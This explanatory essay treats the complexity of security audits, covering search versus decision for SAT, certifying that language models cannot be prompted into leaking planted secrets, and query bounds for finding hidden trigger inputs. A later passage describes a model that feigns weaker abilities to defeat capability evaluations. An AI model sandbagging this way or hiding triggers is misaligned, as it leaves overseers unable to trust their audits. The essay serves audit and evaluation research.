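# When Auditing for an Exploit Is Exactly as Hard as Discovering It

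## What does it mean for auditing and attacking to be equally hard?

In a security audit, the owner of a system, or someone the owner hires, looks for ways to misuse the system before an attacker does. The system may be ordinary software, an encryption scheme or an AI model. Auditors often have help that outsiders lack, such as the source code or the right to run the system as often as they like, but for some systems this help does not make the audit easier than the attack. The two tasks are then equally hard in a sense that mathematicians can make exact. Most of the terms used to describe when this happens come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need.

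A toy system is enough to introduce it. A door lock runs a program that reads three switches, x1, x2 and x3, each set to 0 or 1. The owner wants the door to open only with a key. But a programmer left in a test routine that opens it without one whenever this formula is true (read 1 as true and 0 as false):

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3)

The leftover routine is the *flaw*, the defect that makes misuse possible. A switch setting that opens the door, such as 0, 1, 0, is an *exploit*, an input or sequence of actions that makes a system do something its owner forbids. It is also a *witness*, because anyone who doubts that the flaw is real can set the switches that way and watch the door open. Trying all eight settings of three switches takes a minute, but 300 switches have 2^300 settings, about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for anyone to ever try.

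### Five jobs under one name

People call at least five different jobs on such a lock "auditing".

- Search: produce a setting that opens the door, if one exists.
- Decision: answer yes or no to whether any such setting exists, without having to produce it.
- Certification: establish that no setting in a declared set opens the door. The declared set may be all 2^300 settings, or only those with the first switch at 0.
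- Enumeration: list every setting that opens the door.
- Run-time detection: judge whether one setting, which somebody has just entered, is an attack.

The attacker only has to do the search. A burglar who has 0, 1, 0 doesn't need to prove that the lock is otherwise sound or list the other ways in. A yes/no answer might help the burglar decide whether to keep trying, but isn't necessary. So the claim that auditing is as hard as attacking means little until we specify the auditor's task. For search, the claim can be true almost by definition. For certification, it usually understates the difficulty of the auditor's job, which then looks harder than the attacker's.

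Listing every exploit can be infeasible even when the flaw is obvious. If the test routine opened a 300-switch lock whenever x1 was 1, half of all settings would be exploits, far too many to write down, but deleting one line would stop them all. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) make a similar distinction for language models that might disclose a secret, separating the task of detecting that a model leaks from that of then recovering more leaking prompts.

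Run-time detection, by contrast, is trivial for the toy lock because a guard can evaluate the formula on each incoming setting. It becomes difficult when nobody can write down what counts as an attack.

### Short proofs of yes and of no

For a solver that never errs, decision and certification answer the same question, because the solver's "no" certifies the lock. They differ in what the auditor can show to somebody else. The auditor can back up a "yes" by giving a sceptic the setting to try, but may have nothing comparable to give for a "no".

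Two classes of problems capture this asymmetry. NP contains the yes/no problems in which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives the definition in terms of a checking relation R. A problem L is in NP when there are a quick check R and a fixed number k such that, for every input w,

w ∈ L if and only if some y exists with |y| ≤ |w|^k and R(w, y).

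For the lock, w is the program, y is the switch setting, and R consists of running the program on that setting. "Quick" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This standard is generous, since it counts a program that needs n^100 steps as quick, though, as Cook points out, such a program could never finish even at n = 10.

The class co-NP is the counterpart of NP in which every *no* answer has a short, checkable proof. "Is this lock safe?" belongs there because one exploit proves the answer is no, while a safe lock may have no short proof of its safety. Most theorists expect that the hardest problems in co-NP have no general system of short proofs for *yes* answers. Feng and Stiller proved that the same distinction applies to leaks from language models.

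Theorists compare problems using *reductions*. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any solver for B into a solver for A, with a stated amount of extra computation. If that amount is small, A cannot be much harder than B. The lock's decision problem is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true. Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to SAT in polynomial time. Problems in NP with this property are *NP-complete*. A quick method that worked on every lock of this kind would therefore give a quick method for everything in NP. Whether such a method exists is the open question of P versus NP, where P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that none exists.

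### From a yes to an exploit

An auditor who can solve the search problem can solve the decision problem by running the search and answering yes if it returns a witness. The other direction is less obvious. Suppose a company sells a scanner that returns only yes or no, to avoid helping attackers. How much harder is it to get the exploit than to get that answer?

For SAT, hardly harder at all. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, sets out the standard procedure. Ask first whether the whole formula has a solution. If it does, fix one variable at 0, simplify, and ask again. After a yes, keep the 0. After a no, the variable must be 1, because the previous answer guaranteed that one of the two values works. Then move to the next variable. On the three-switch lock the procedure runs like this:

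| Question | What remains of the formula | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be true at all? | the whole formula | yes | the lock has an exploit |
| With x1 = 0? | x2 and (not x2 or not x3) | yes | keep x1 = 0 |
| With x1 = 0, x2 = 0? | false | no | x2 must be 1 |
| With x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0? | true | yes | keep x3 = 0 |

Four questions yield the setting 0, 1, 0. In general, n variables take n + 1 questions, so finding an exploit for a 300-switch lock takes 301. The procedure works because fixing one variable in a formula leaves a shorter formula, which the same solver can handle. *The Power of Self-Reducibility* (Hemaspaandra, 2019) traces this property, called self-reducibility, to work of the 1970s. If the company's scanner is accurate and accepts modified programs, the company's discretion therefore protects very little, because a burglar can submit a few hundred variants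 of the lock and work out the exploit from the answers.

The same procedure can enumerate every solution. If we add a clause that excludes 0, 1, 0 and run the procedure again, it returns 1, 0, 1. If we exclude that as well, the answer to the first question is no, so the list is complete. Every full enumeration therefore ends with a certification that no solutions remain.

However, each question in the reduction can be about as long as the original formula, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the formula's length, even if the solver takes no time beyond reading each question. *On Quasilinear Time Complexity Theory*, by Naik, Regan and Sivakumar, gives strong reason to doubt that a cleverer procedure could come close to linear time. If search reduced to decision for SAT in quasilinear time (n multiplied by some power of log n), then all of NP would be solvable in quasi-polynomial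 time, which is far faster than theorists expect.

The questions also have to be asked in order, since each depends on the previous answer. Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985), in *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, found that the two are equivalent for ordinary step-by-step computation, but that the matter is much less clear for fast parallel computation. For someone with a thousand machines and one afternoon, the difference in difficulty between getting a yes/no answer and finding an exploit may be larger than the count of 301 suggests.

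A less reliable solver causes more trouble still. The textbook argument assumes correct answers on every formula, and real scanners are at best right on most of the inputs that people usually give them. Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* explains that the usual argument does not carry over directly to such solvers. The procedure puts questions of its own making, and a solver that does well on typical formulas may do badly on those. Even a solver that was right 99 times in 100, with independent errors, would get all 301 answers right only about 5 per cent of the time. Trying the resulting setting on the lock would at least expose a failure. (For suitably random instances a more careful reduction does restore the equivalence.)

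### Knowing that a lock opens without knowing how

Unlike with SAT, finding an exploit for some locks seems much harder than deciding whether one exists. Suppose the lock has a keypad instead of switches, and its flaw is that the door opens for anyone who types a divisor of some long number N, other than 1 and N itself. An exploit exists exactly when N is composite, which a computer can test in polynomial time. Finding an exploit means factoring N, and nobody has published a fast method for doing that on an ordinary computer, so an auditor can be certain that the lock has a flaw and still be unable to open the door.

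The step-by-step procedure fails here because its second question would be something like "does N have a divisor that begins with a 1?", which a compositeness test cannot answer. Cook considers a yes/no question that does work, "does N have a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a?", where a can vary. With a solver for this question, one can find the smallest prime divisor by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about log₂ N questions, or some 660 for a 200-digit number. So whether a yes/no tool is nearly as good as an exploit-finder depends on which questions it can answer.

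In other cases, the yes/no answer is known in advance. Any function that sends 2N inputs to only N outputs must send two of them to the same output. *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025) studies problems of this type, in which a solution always exists and the only difficulty is finding it. If a lock opened for any such pair of inputs, an auditor would know without any computation that it was insecure.

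Bellare and Goldwasser (1991), in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, indicate that choosing a different kind of witness does not always close these gaps. They construct a problem in NP for which search does not reduce to decision under any choice of witness, assuming that the complexity classes deterministic and nondeterministic double exponential time differ. The result does not apply to NP-complete problems such as SAT, for which, as they note, search always reduces to decision.

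Knowing where the flaw is may not help either. *Existence versus Exploitation* (Hemaspaandra and Narváez, 2017) studies small sets of variables that, once given values, let a simple routine settle the rest of a formula. (The paper calls such a set a backdoor, which is unrelated to the kind that someone plants in a system on purpose and knows how to trigger.) It presents families of formulas in which the set can be found quickly, yet deciding whether the formula has a solution remains NP-complete. An auditor examining a lock with a million switches might learn that only 100 matter and still face 2^100 ways to set them.

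### Three meanings of "exactly as hard"

One possible meaning is that the two sides solve *the same problem*. The auditor and the burglar each receive the lock's program and look for one setting that opens the door, so no theorem is needed to show that their problems are the same. But solving it may take one side more work than the other. If the programmer planted the test routine deliberately, the programmer already knows the setting 0, 1, 0, while the auditor has to search for it from scratch.

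It can also mean that two different problems *reduce to each other*, with some loss. Deciding whether a SAT formula has a solution and finding one are equally hard in this sense, and cryptographers use a related reduction for hidden keys. The loss may be extra queries, a squared running time or a weaker guarantee, and it can affect one resource but not another.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves an equivalence between robust detection and robust classification. Suppose a lock has a camera and opens for its owner's face, and an attacker can alter a picture by at most some distance ε. A robust classifier must name the right person in every altered picture. A robust detector must name the right person in the unaltered picture, but on an altered one it may either name the right person or refuse. This task, run-time detection, looks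 easier. Yet any detector robust up to distance ε yields a classifier robust up to ε/2, with an error rate no higher. When the detector refuses a picture, the classifier searches within ε/2 for a picture that the detector accepts, and copies its label. If the attacker altered the picture by at most ε/2, at least one such picture exists, because the unaltered original is within range. Any accepted picture the classifier finds is within ε of the original, and a detector that is robust on the original never accepts a wrong label within that distance.

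This construction requires no new training data, and a similar one works in the opposite direction, so the two tasks are equally hard in terms of data, up to a factor of 2 in distance. The theorem leaves open whether they are also equally hard in computing time, because the construction has to search all nearby pictures for an accepted one, and that search is intractable in general for a neural network. Hence, as Tramèr notes, proofs that robust classification takes too much computation do not carry over to detection.

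Finally, "exactly as hard" can mean that the auditor and the attacker *spend the same money and time in practice*, say $500 and two days each per exploit. Only measurement can establish this, and the result holds only for the tools, access and date of the measurement. Equal spending neither follows from a reduction between the two problems nor implies one. Two problems can reduce to each other even though one takes ten thousand steps and the other a hundred million, and two unrelated problems can happen to take the same money and time this year.

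Suppose the toy lock meets the strictest version of equal difficulty. The auditor and the burglar have the same program and the same yes/no solver, each question takes them the same effort, and the auditor goes first. After four questions the auditor finds the setting 0, 1, 0 and blocks only that one. The burglar then asks four questions about the patched lock, finds 1, 0, 1 and opens it. If the auditor had deleted the test routine instead, the burglar would have asked one question and received a no. The search was exactly as hard for both sides in either case, so equal difficulty alone doesn't determine whether the advantage goes to the side that searches first or the side that needs only one setting.

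## Why does an audit that finds nothing fail to prove safety?

The burglar could rely on the solver's "no" about the repaired lock because that solver never makes mistakes. Most audits provide weaker evidence, because the team tries only a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and reports no exploit if none of them works. How strongly that result supports safety depends on the inputs the team didn't try and on whether any argument covers them.

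Feng and Stiller studied this for one kind of misuse, in which an attacker gets a language model to disclose a secret, such as an access code from its training data. They proved how hard it is to certify that no prompt extracts the secret, and measured how often a limited audit misses a real leak.

### What counts as a leak

Their definition starts with a *prompt domain*, the set of prompts that the attacker may send. It can contain every string up to L tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), or only a smaller set that the company declares. Next comes a *decoding rule*, which fixes how the model's probabilities for the next token turn into text. Under greedy decoding the model always outputs the most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. Under random decoding the reply also depends on chance, which Feng and Stiller represent as a string r of m coin flips.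 Finally, a *judge* J reads the reply and returns 1 if it is a leak and 0 if it isn't. Writing M(p; r) for the reply to prompt p with coin flips r, the leak probability of a prompt is

q(p) = the fraction of the 2^m possible strings r for which J(M(p; r)) = 1.

With greedy decoding m is 0, so q(p) can only be 0 or 1.

The judge could undo common encodings before looking for the code, so that a model that prints the code backwards also counts as leaking. But the judge has to be a program that runs in polynomial time, and the theory doesn't cover disclosures that no such program recognises. Any certificate therefore holds only for a particular judge, domain and decoding rule.

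### From one leak to a working defence

Deciding whether any prompt leaks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a leak has a short witness, the prompt and the coin flips, which anyone can check by running the model and the judge once. To show that it is NP-hard, Feng and Stiller take an arbitrary formula and build a model that reads its prompt as a list of switch settings. The model prints the secret if the settings make the formula true and something harmless if they don't. With the toy lock's formula, only the prompts 010 and 101 would leak. A quick method that could always tell whether such a model leaks would therefore solve SAT quickly.

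The models in this proof are fairly simple. The part that evaluates the formula has two layers of simple gates. The first layer has one gate for each clause, and the second has a single gate that checks that every clause holds. Another version of the proof uses the same fixed transformer (the type of network behind current language models) for every formula. The transformer reads the formula from a fixed opening of the prompt, and the attacker supplies the rest of the prompt.

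Certifying that *no* prompt leaks is co-NP-complete under greedy decoding. The same construction proves this, because the model built from a formula is safe exactly when the formula has no solution. As with the toy lock, one prompt is enough to prove a leak, but no system of short proofs covers every safe model unless NP equals co-NP. Some safe models do have short proofs, such as a model that ignores its prompt and always prints "hello". Without a proof, the auditor can only try prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, so a billion clean replies leave nearly all of them untested.

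Random decoding makes certification even harder. A company that samples its replies may accept a small risk, so it must certify that q(p) is at most some threshold τ for every prompt. Checking this exactly is difficult even for one prompt, because it requires counting the coin-flip strings that lead to a leak. Harmful replies are likewise too numerous to enumerate, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives rigorous upper and lower bounds on their probability instead.

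PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all coin-flip strings lead to a yes. Feng and Stiller proved that certification under random decoding is complete for co-NP^PP, the class of problems that would be in co-NP if the checker could get instant answers to PP questions. Their proof divides a formula's variables into two groups, the first set by the attacker's prompt and the second by the coin flips. Some prompt then leaks more than half the time exactly when some setting of the first group makes the formula true for most settings of the second. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard complete problem for NP^PP. A few extra coin flips shift the threshold from one half to any other fixed fraction between 0 and 1.

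At τ = 0 the problem is co-NP-complete again, since one leaking reply refutes the claim. Above 0 the attacker's task gets harder too, because one leaking reply doesn't prove that a prompt leaks more often than the threshold allows. Running the prompt repeatedly mostly solves this. If its leak rate q(p) differs from τ by more than a gap g, 1/g² runs give the right verdict at least 86 per cent of the time, so a gap of 5 percentage points takes 400 runs. The auditor can run the same test on any one prompt but still has to cover all the others.

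Suppose the company now wants to repair the model with a modification of limited length that preserves a given list of ordinary replies and stops every leak. Under greedy decoding, deciding whether such a modification exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy. The extra level comes from asking whether a modification *exists* that works against *every* prompt. The proof again uses a formula with two groups of variables, where the designer sets one group through the modification and the attacker sets the other through the prompt. If the designer only has to choose from a short list of ready-made modifications, the problem drops to co-NP-complete, because one leaking prompt is enough to rule out a bad candidate.

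The company may be able to avoid this problem by running the judge on every reply before sending it and replacing each leaking reply with a fixed harmless one. Nobody would then need to certify the underlying model. This is run-time detection, which was also trivial for the toy lock. It requires a filter that the attacker can't bypass, and it stops only the leaks that the judge recognises.

### Designs that make certification affordable

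These results cover every model that a polynomial-time program can express. Feng and Stiller also found a restricted design for which certification is quick, and showed that a small change to it makes certification hard again.

A transformer moves information between positions in a text through *attention*. An attention head computes a weighted average of values from other positions, and it can be local, covering only the last w tokens, or global, covering everything before it. In the tractable design, D − 1 local layers come first, and one global head then averages over the whole prompt. The model decodes greedily and leaks exactly when

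f = β + A/B > 0,

where β is a constant, and A and B are sums with one term for each position. B is always positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change the sign, and the condition becomes A + βB > 0. That is a plain sum. Apart from the final position, which the algorithm handles separately, each of its terms depends on a window of at most R = 1 + (D − 1)(w − 1) neighbouring tokens.

An algorithm can therefore move through the prompt from left to right, tracking the last R − 1 tokens and the largest total that any prompt could have reached so far. If the largest final total isn't positive, no prompt leaks, and the algorithm has shown this without trying each prompt. With a vocabulary of two tokens, prompts of 1,000 tokens and R = 10, there are 2^1000 prompts but only about a thousand possible windows at each position. The algorithm repeats its pass for each window that could end the prompt,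 so it takes roughly a billion steps. For a fixed vocabulary, the running time is polynomial as long as R grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length.

Replacing the local layers with a second global layer, again with a single head, makes certification co-NP-complete. The proof uses the MAX-CUT problem, which asks whether someone can divide the points of a network into two groups so that at least K of its links run between the groups. The prompt assigns each point to a group. The first global layer works out, at a separate position for each link, whether that link crosses, and the second adds up the results and leaks if the total reaches K. The two ends of a link can be far apart in the prompt, so an algorithm that remembers only the last few tokens no longer works. (A single global layer with two heads is also hard to certify exactly, but there the hard cases may turn on exponentially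 small numerical differences. The two-layer cases don't.)

So a designer can, at least in principle, make certification tractable by limiting how the model combines distant parts of its input. That limit could make the model much less useful. Current language models stack many global layers, and Feng and Stiller did not test whether a model confined to the tractable design could perform any practical task. Their constructions use idealised transformers with a two-way output, and their proofs don't show how hard it is to certify a particular pretrained model.

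### An audit with known answers

Feng and Stiller trained two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on made-up 16-character secrets, and also trained them to refuse requests for those secrets. Two models, three levels of refusal training and eight secrets gave 48 pairs of a secret and a model version. For each pair, they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight role framings, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure, and ran them all under greedy decoding. The secret leaked on at least one prompt in 30 pairs and on none in the other 18.

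With the complete answers in hand, they could calculate what a cheaper audit would have missed. An auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would miss every leak in an expected 41.06 per cent of the 30 leaking pairs, or about 12 of them. If w of the N prompts leak and the auditor tries B, the chance of missing them all is C(N − w, B) / C(N, B), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It depends heavily on w:

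| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.75% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 63.6% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27.4% | 569 |

Four of the 30 pairs had exactly one leaking prompt. Thirteen had seven or fewer, and these account for most of the expected misses.

Feng and Stiller also tried a rule that favours prompts resembling those that have already leaked. It typically found 27.55 per cent of a pair's leaking prompts within 256 tries, against 6.25 per cent for random choice. But it missed every leak in 43.33 per cent of the leaking pairs, about as many as random choice did. The rule can't guide the search until a first leak has been found, and in a pair with very few leaks, finding the first takes most of the effort.

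If an auditor tests 256 random prompts and none leak, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak. That gives little reassurance to a company that wants none to leak.

Even the complete check missed a pair that could leak its secret. When Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in batches of eight, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30. The additional pair leaked on one prompt in the batched run and on none when the prompts ran one at a time. An earlier search with different prompts had also extracted that pair's secret. The one-at-a-time check was correct about its own 4,096 prompts and its own way of running the model, but the secret could still be extracted under other conditions.

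### How many queries does a black box need?

An auditor who can only send inputs and read replies has *black-box* access. Certifying a system as safe this way takes many tests, and the proof needs no assumption about P versus NP. Feng and Stiller give the standard argument. Suppose a deterministic auditor declares a system safe after testing all but one of N inputs. Another system could behave identically on those inputs and fail on the untested one, and the auditor would wrongly declare that system safe too. An auditor who is right about every possible system must therefore test all N inputs before declaring a system safe.

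An auditor who accepts some risk of error can stop earlier. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs, which make up a fraction ε of the inputs that testers draw. Each random test misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To push this below a tolerated miss rate η, it is enough to take

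m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

For a trigger rate of one in a million and a miss rate of 5 per cent, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so the auditor needs about 3 million queries. At one per second that takes 35 days. (Srivastava states the formula as a requirement, while the derivation shows that this many queries suffice. The exact minimum here is only two queries lower.)

An attacker who draws inputs in the same way also needs 3 million queries for a 95 per cent chance of a hit, so the search takes both the same number of queries. But the attacker can stop at the first hit, which comes after a million queries on average, and has a working exploit. An auditor who makes all 3 million queries without a hit has only evidence that the trigger rate is below one in a million. A lock with 300 switches could meet that limit and still have about 2 × 10^84 settings that open the door.

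Against the worst triggers, an auditor who chooses each query in light of earlier replies can do little better than one who queries at random. Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so each new input has the same chance ε of being a trigger, whatever the auditor has seen so far. The chance of finding one in m queries is therefore at most mε. If ε is one in a million, 50,000 carefully chosen queries succeed at most 5 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of success takes at least 950,000. Random querying needs about 3 million for the same chance, so choosing queries adaptively could reduce the number by a factor of about three at best.

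Triggers in real systems may leave more clues. In a separate experiment on 423 pairs of secrets and model versions, Feng and Stiller used a search that scores each reply by the longest piece of the secret it contains, so it can make progress before the first full leak. The average share of secrets it failed to recover fell from 82.21 per cent after 16 queries to 51.13 per cent after 256. They didn't compare it with random prompts, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the scoring rather than from the extra queries. The scoring also requires knowing the secret, which an auditor usually does and an outside attacker doesn't.

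Worst-case hardness does not show that typical systems are hard to audit. A proof of NP-completeness needs only some hard instances, and Srivastava notes that the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models hide triggers in this way. The planted secrets suggest that ordinary cases vary a great deal. In one version of the larger model, one secret leaked on 722 of the 4,096 prompts, so a random tester would find a leak after about six tries, while another leaked on only one prompt. After a fairly short run of clean replies, an auditor can rule out a secret like the first but not one like the second.

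### Reading a zero

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the statistics of zero failures to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934. A handy version is the rule of three: after n clean independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to eight public collections of harmful requests. A model that responds harmfully to one request in a thousand would have a 73.1 per cent chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59.4 per cent chance on AdvBench, which has 520. Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest collection has 2,100. For a harm rate of one in a hundred, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight collections have at least that many. Most of these collections can therefore rule out common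 failures, but a company with millions of users also has to worry about rare ones.

Published results of zero are often hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several AI developers and finds that they count different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. If a result of "0%" is published without the number of trials or the rounding rule, it might even be a small nonzero rate that was rounded down.

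A more careful auditor can decide in advance how much evidence is enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule. The auditor draws random inputs and keeps updating an upper bound on the probability that the next input will produce a failure of a kind not yet seen. Testing ends when the bound falls below a chosen threshold, and the guarantee holds even though the data determine when testing stops. But the basic version requires independent draws from one distribution, so its guarantee doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

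Ordinary users can cause the same problem unintentionally. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose snow appears in one in a million test cases but half of the trips in actual use, and an unsafe car always fails in it. After 10,000 random tests, any estimate of the failure rate in use will be off by at least 12 percentage points on average for either the unsafe car or a safe one that behaves identically outside snow.

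All these calculations assume that the system doesn't adjust its behaviour to the test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail when the audit is checking that a model lacks some dangerous ability. Questioning soon exposes someone who falsely claims to read French, but it may not expose someone who reads French and pretends not to. Similarly, a model that can tell apart everything its evaluator can, and perhaps more, can answer as if it noticed less. If it imitates a weaker model exactly, no test of its behaviour will expose it, however many queries the evaluator makes.

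Looking inside the model may help, though how much depends on what the auditor wants to detect. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits with different amounts of access, queries and computing. Access to a network's internal layers was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Extra queries and computing helped more with estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. But Mahran's limit also applies to internal measurements. If an instrument gives the same reading for two different internal states, it can't show which of them the model is in.

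## Which audits have been proved equivalent to hard learning problems?

Feng and Stiller showed that a tool that could always find a leak would also solve SAT, a problem in logic. Researchers have proved that two other kinds of audit are equivalent to learning from data. One checks whether a decision rule treats some group of people unfairly, and the other checks whether somebody has tampered with a picture. Both equivalences consist of reductions in each direction, but they preserve different resources.

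### An unfair group that simple checks miss

Suppose a bank receives 400 loan applications, 100 each from black men, black women, white men and white women. It accepts all the black men and white women, and rejects all the black women and white men. An auditor who only compares men with women, or black applicants with white ones, misses this pattern because the bank accepts half of each group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses the pattern to argue that an audit should cover combinations of attributes as well as single ones.

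*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites a court case in which this problem came up, DeGraffenreid v General Motors. Five Black women sued over the company's seniority system, and the court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women. The judge was concerned that protected classes would proliferate.

The number of groups is also a computational problem. Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups for d protected attributes, so 30 attributes give about a billion. The amount of data needed to measure all these groups grows only in proportion to d, but checking them one at a time soon takes too long. An auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. The auditor therefore must choose a class G of groups in advance. G might contain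 every combination of the attributes, or every *halfspace*, meaning the set of people for whom some weighted sum of the attributes exceeds some threshold.

Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a group g by the violation αβ, where α is the group's share of the population and β is the gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. Multiplying by α makes a gap count for less in a group that is too small to measure well. Black women make up 1/4 of the bank's applicants. The bank accepts none of them and half of applicants overall, so the gap is 1/2 and the violation is 1/8.

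The auditor sees people's protected attributes and the bank's decisions, but not the other data the bank used. A (γ, γ′)-auditor, with γ′ no larger than γ, must run in polynomial time and meet the following requirements with high probability. If some group in G has a violation above γ, the auditor must name a group with a violation of at least γ′. If no group's violation exceeds γ′, it must answer "fair". The named group is a witness, since anyone can confirm the violation by counting acceptances. Such an auditor also certifies, because its answer "fair" rules out, with high probability, any violation above γ.

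### Finding the group by predicting the decisions

The matching learning problem is *weak agnostic learning*. A learner receives examples with yes/no labels and looks for a rule in G that predicts the labels. The problem is "agnostic" because no rule in G is assumed to fit well, and "weak" because the learner only has to beat random guessing. An (ε, ε′)-weak agnostic learner must find a rule with error at most 1/2 − ε′ whenever some rule in G has error at most 1/2 − ε.

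We can connect auditing to learning by treating each group as a rule that predicts "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else, with the bank's decisions as the labels. The rule "not a black woman" is right about 300 of the 400 applicants, or 75 per cent, and fails only on the white men. A rule based on race or gender alone is right at most 50 per cent of the time.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this works in general for classifiers that accept exactly half the population, provided that G contains the complement of each of its groups. For any γ > 0 and any small slack ε:

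- A (γ, γ − ε)-weak agnostic learner for G yields a (γ, (γ − ε)/2)-auditor.
- A (γ/2, γ/2 − ε)-auditor for G yields a (γ, γ/2 − ε)-weak agnostic learner.

The proof needs two lemmas, one for each direction of translation. To turn an unfair group into a predictor, suppose the bank accepts the group's members at a rate of 1/2 + β. The rule that predicts "accepted" for members is then right about that fraction of them. Everyone else must have an acceptance rate below 1/2, because the overall rate is 1/2, so predicting "rejected" for them is right more than half the time. The total accuracy is above

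α(1/2 + β) + (1 − α)/2 = 1/2 + αβ.

If the bank disfavours the group, as with black women, the complement serves as the predictor instead.

To turn a predictor into an unfair group, suppose a rule f beats a coin flip by at least γ. Its advantage splits into a part from the people it marks as accepted (f = 1) and a part from the rest (f = 0):

(Pr[accepted | f = 1] − 1/2) · Pr[f = 1] + (Pr[rejected | f = 0] − 1/2) · Pr[f = 0] ≥ γ.

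At least one of the two terms is at least γ/2. Each term is a group's size multiplied by a gap in acceptance rates, so it equals that group's violation. "Not a black woman" has an advantage of 1/4, and the lemma correctly guarantees a violation of at least 1/8.

This halving is the theorem's loss of a factor of two, and it is mostly a matter of units. The bound in the first lemma is looser than necessary. In the bank example it guarantees only 62.5 per cent accuracy, but the true figure is 75. The proof assumes that the bank accepts half of the people outside the group, when it actually accepts fewer or more. Counting them exactly gives an accuracy of 1/2 + 2αβ, so for a bank that accepts half its applicants, a predictor's advantage is always twice the violation.

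The condition that the bank accepts half matters more. Suppose it accepts 10 per cent of applicants, all of them from one half of the population. A rule predicting that everyone in that half is accepted, and no one else, is right 60 per cent of the time. A rule predicting that everyone is rejected is right 90 per cent of the time but identifies no group, and a learner that maximizes accuracy alone would choose it. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by comparing only groups of the same size, among which a more accurate rule always means a larger violation. Their auditor runs the learner once for each of a series of sizes. Dividing the range from 10 to 90 per cent of the population into 100 steps lowers the violation it finds by at most 0.016.

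### Hard in theory, often workable in practice

Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple rules, so auditing is too. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, there are populations on which no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the auditing problem for combinations of yes/no attributes or for halfspaces. The same holds when the auditor compares false positive rates, because that amounts to auditing only the people whose true label is negative.

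People nevertheless routinely train classifiers with methods that have no worst-case guarantee, such as logistic regression and neural networks. The equivalence applies to each data set separately, so if logistic regression can predict the bank's decisions from the protected attributes in the bank's own data, its predictions identify a candidate for an unfair group, which the auditor can verify by counting.

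A heuristic that finds nothing provides much weaker evidence. Hsu and colleagues point out that the linear regression used in earlier experiments gives no guarantee even in principle. Commercial optimisation solvers can also wrongly report "no solution", because some of their speed comes from numerical approximations and search shortcuts. An auditor therefore can't treat that answer as proof of fairness.

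Well-behaved data help somewhat. Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), for which efficient learners for halfspaces already existed. The original reduction could not use these learners because it requires a weak learner. An error guaranteed to be at most twice the best possible is useful when the best is 5 per cent, but not when the best is 45 per cent, because the guarantee then allows an error of 90 per cent. Boosting, the usual way to strengthen a weak learner, reweights the data, which may then no longer be Gaussian.

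Hsu and colleagues used their own reduction to obtain the first polynomial-time approximation scheme for this kind of audit, meaning an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy. It covers *homogeneous* halfspaces, whose boundary passes through the centre of the population. For halfspaces with arbitrary thresholds, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee anything useful, assuming that a certain cryptographic problem is hard. For these halfspaces, even answering yes or no without naming a group is hard.

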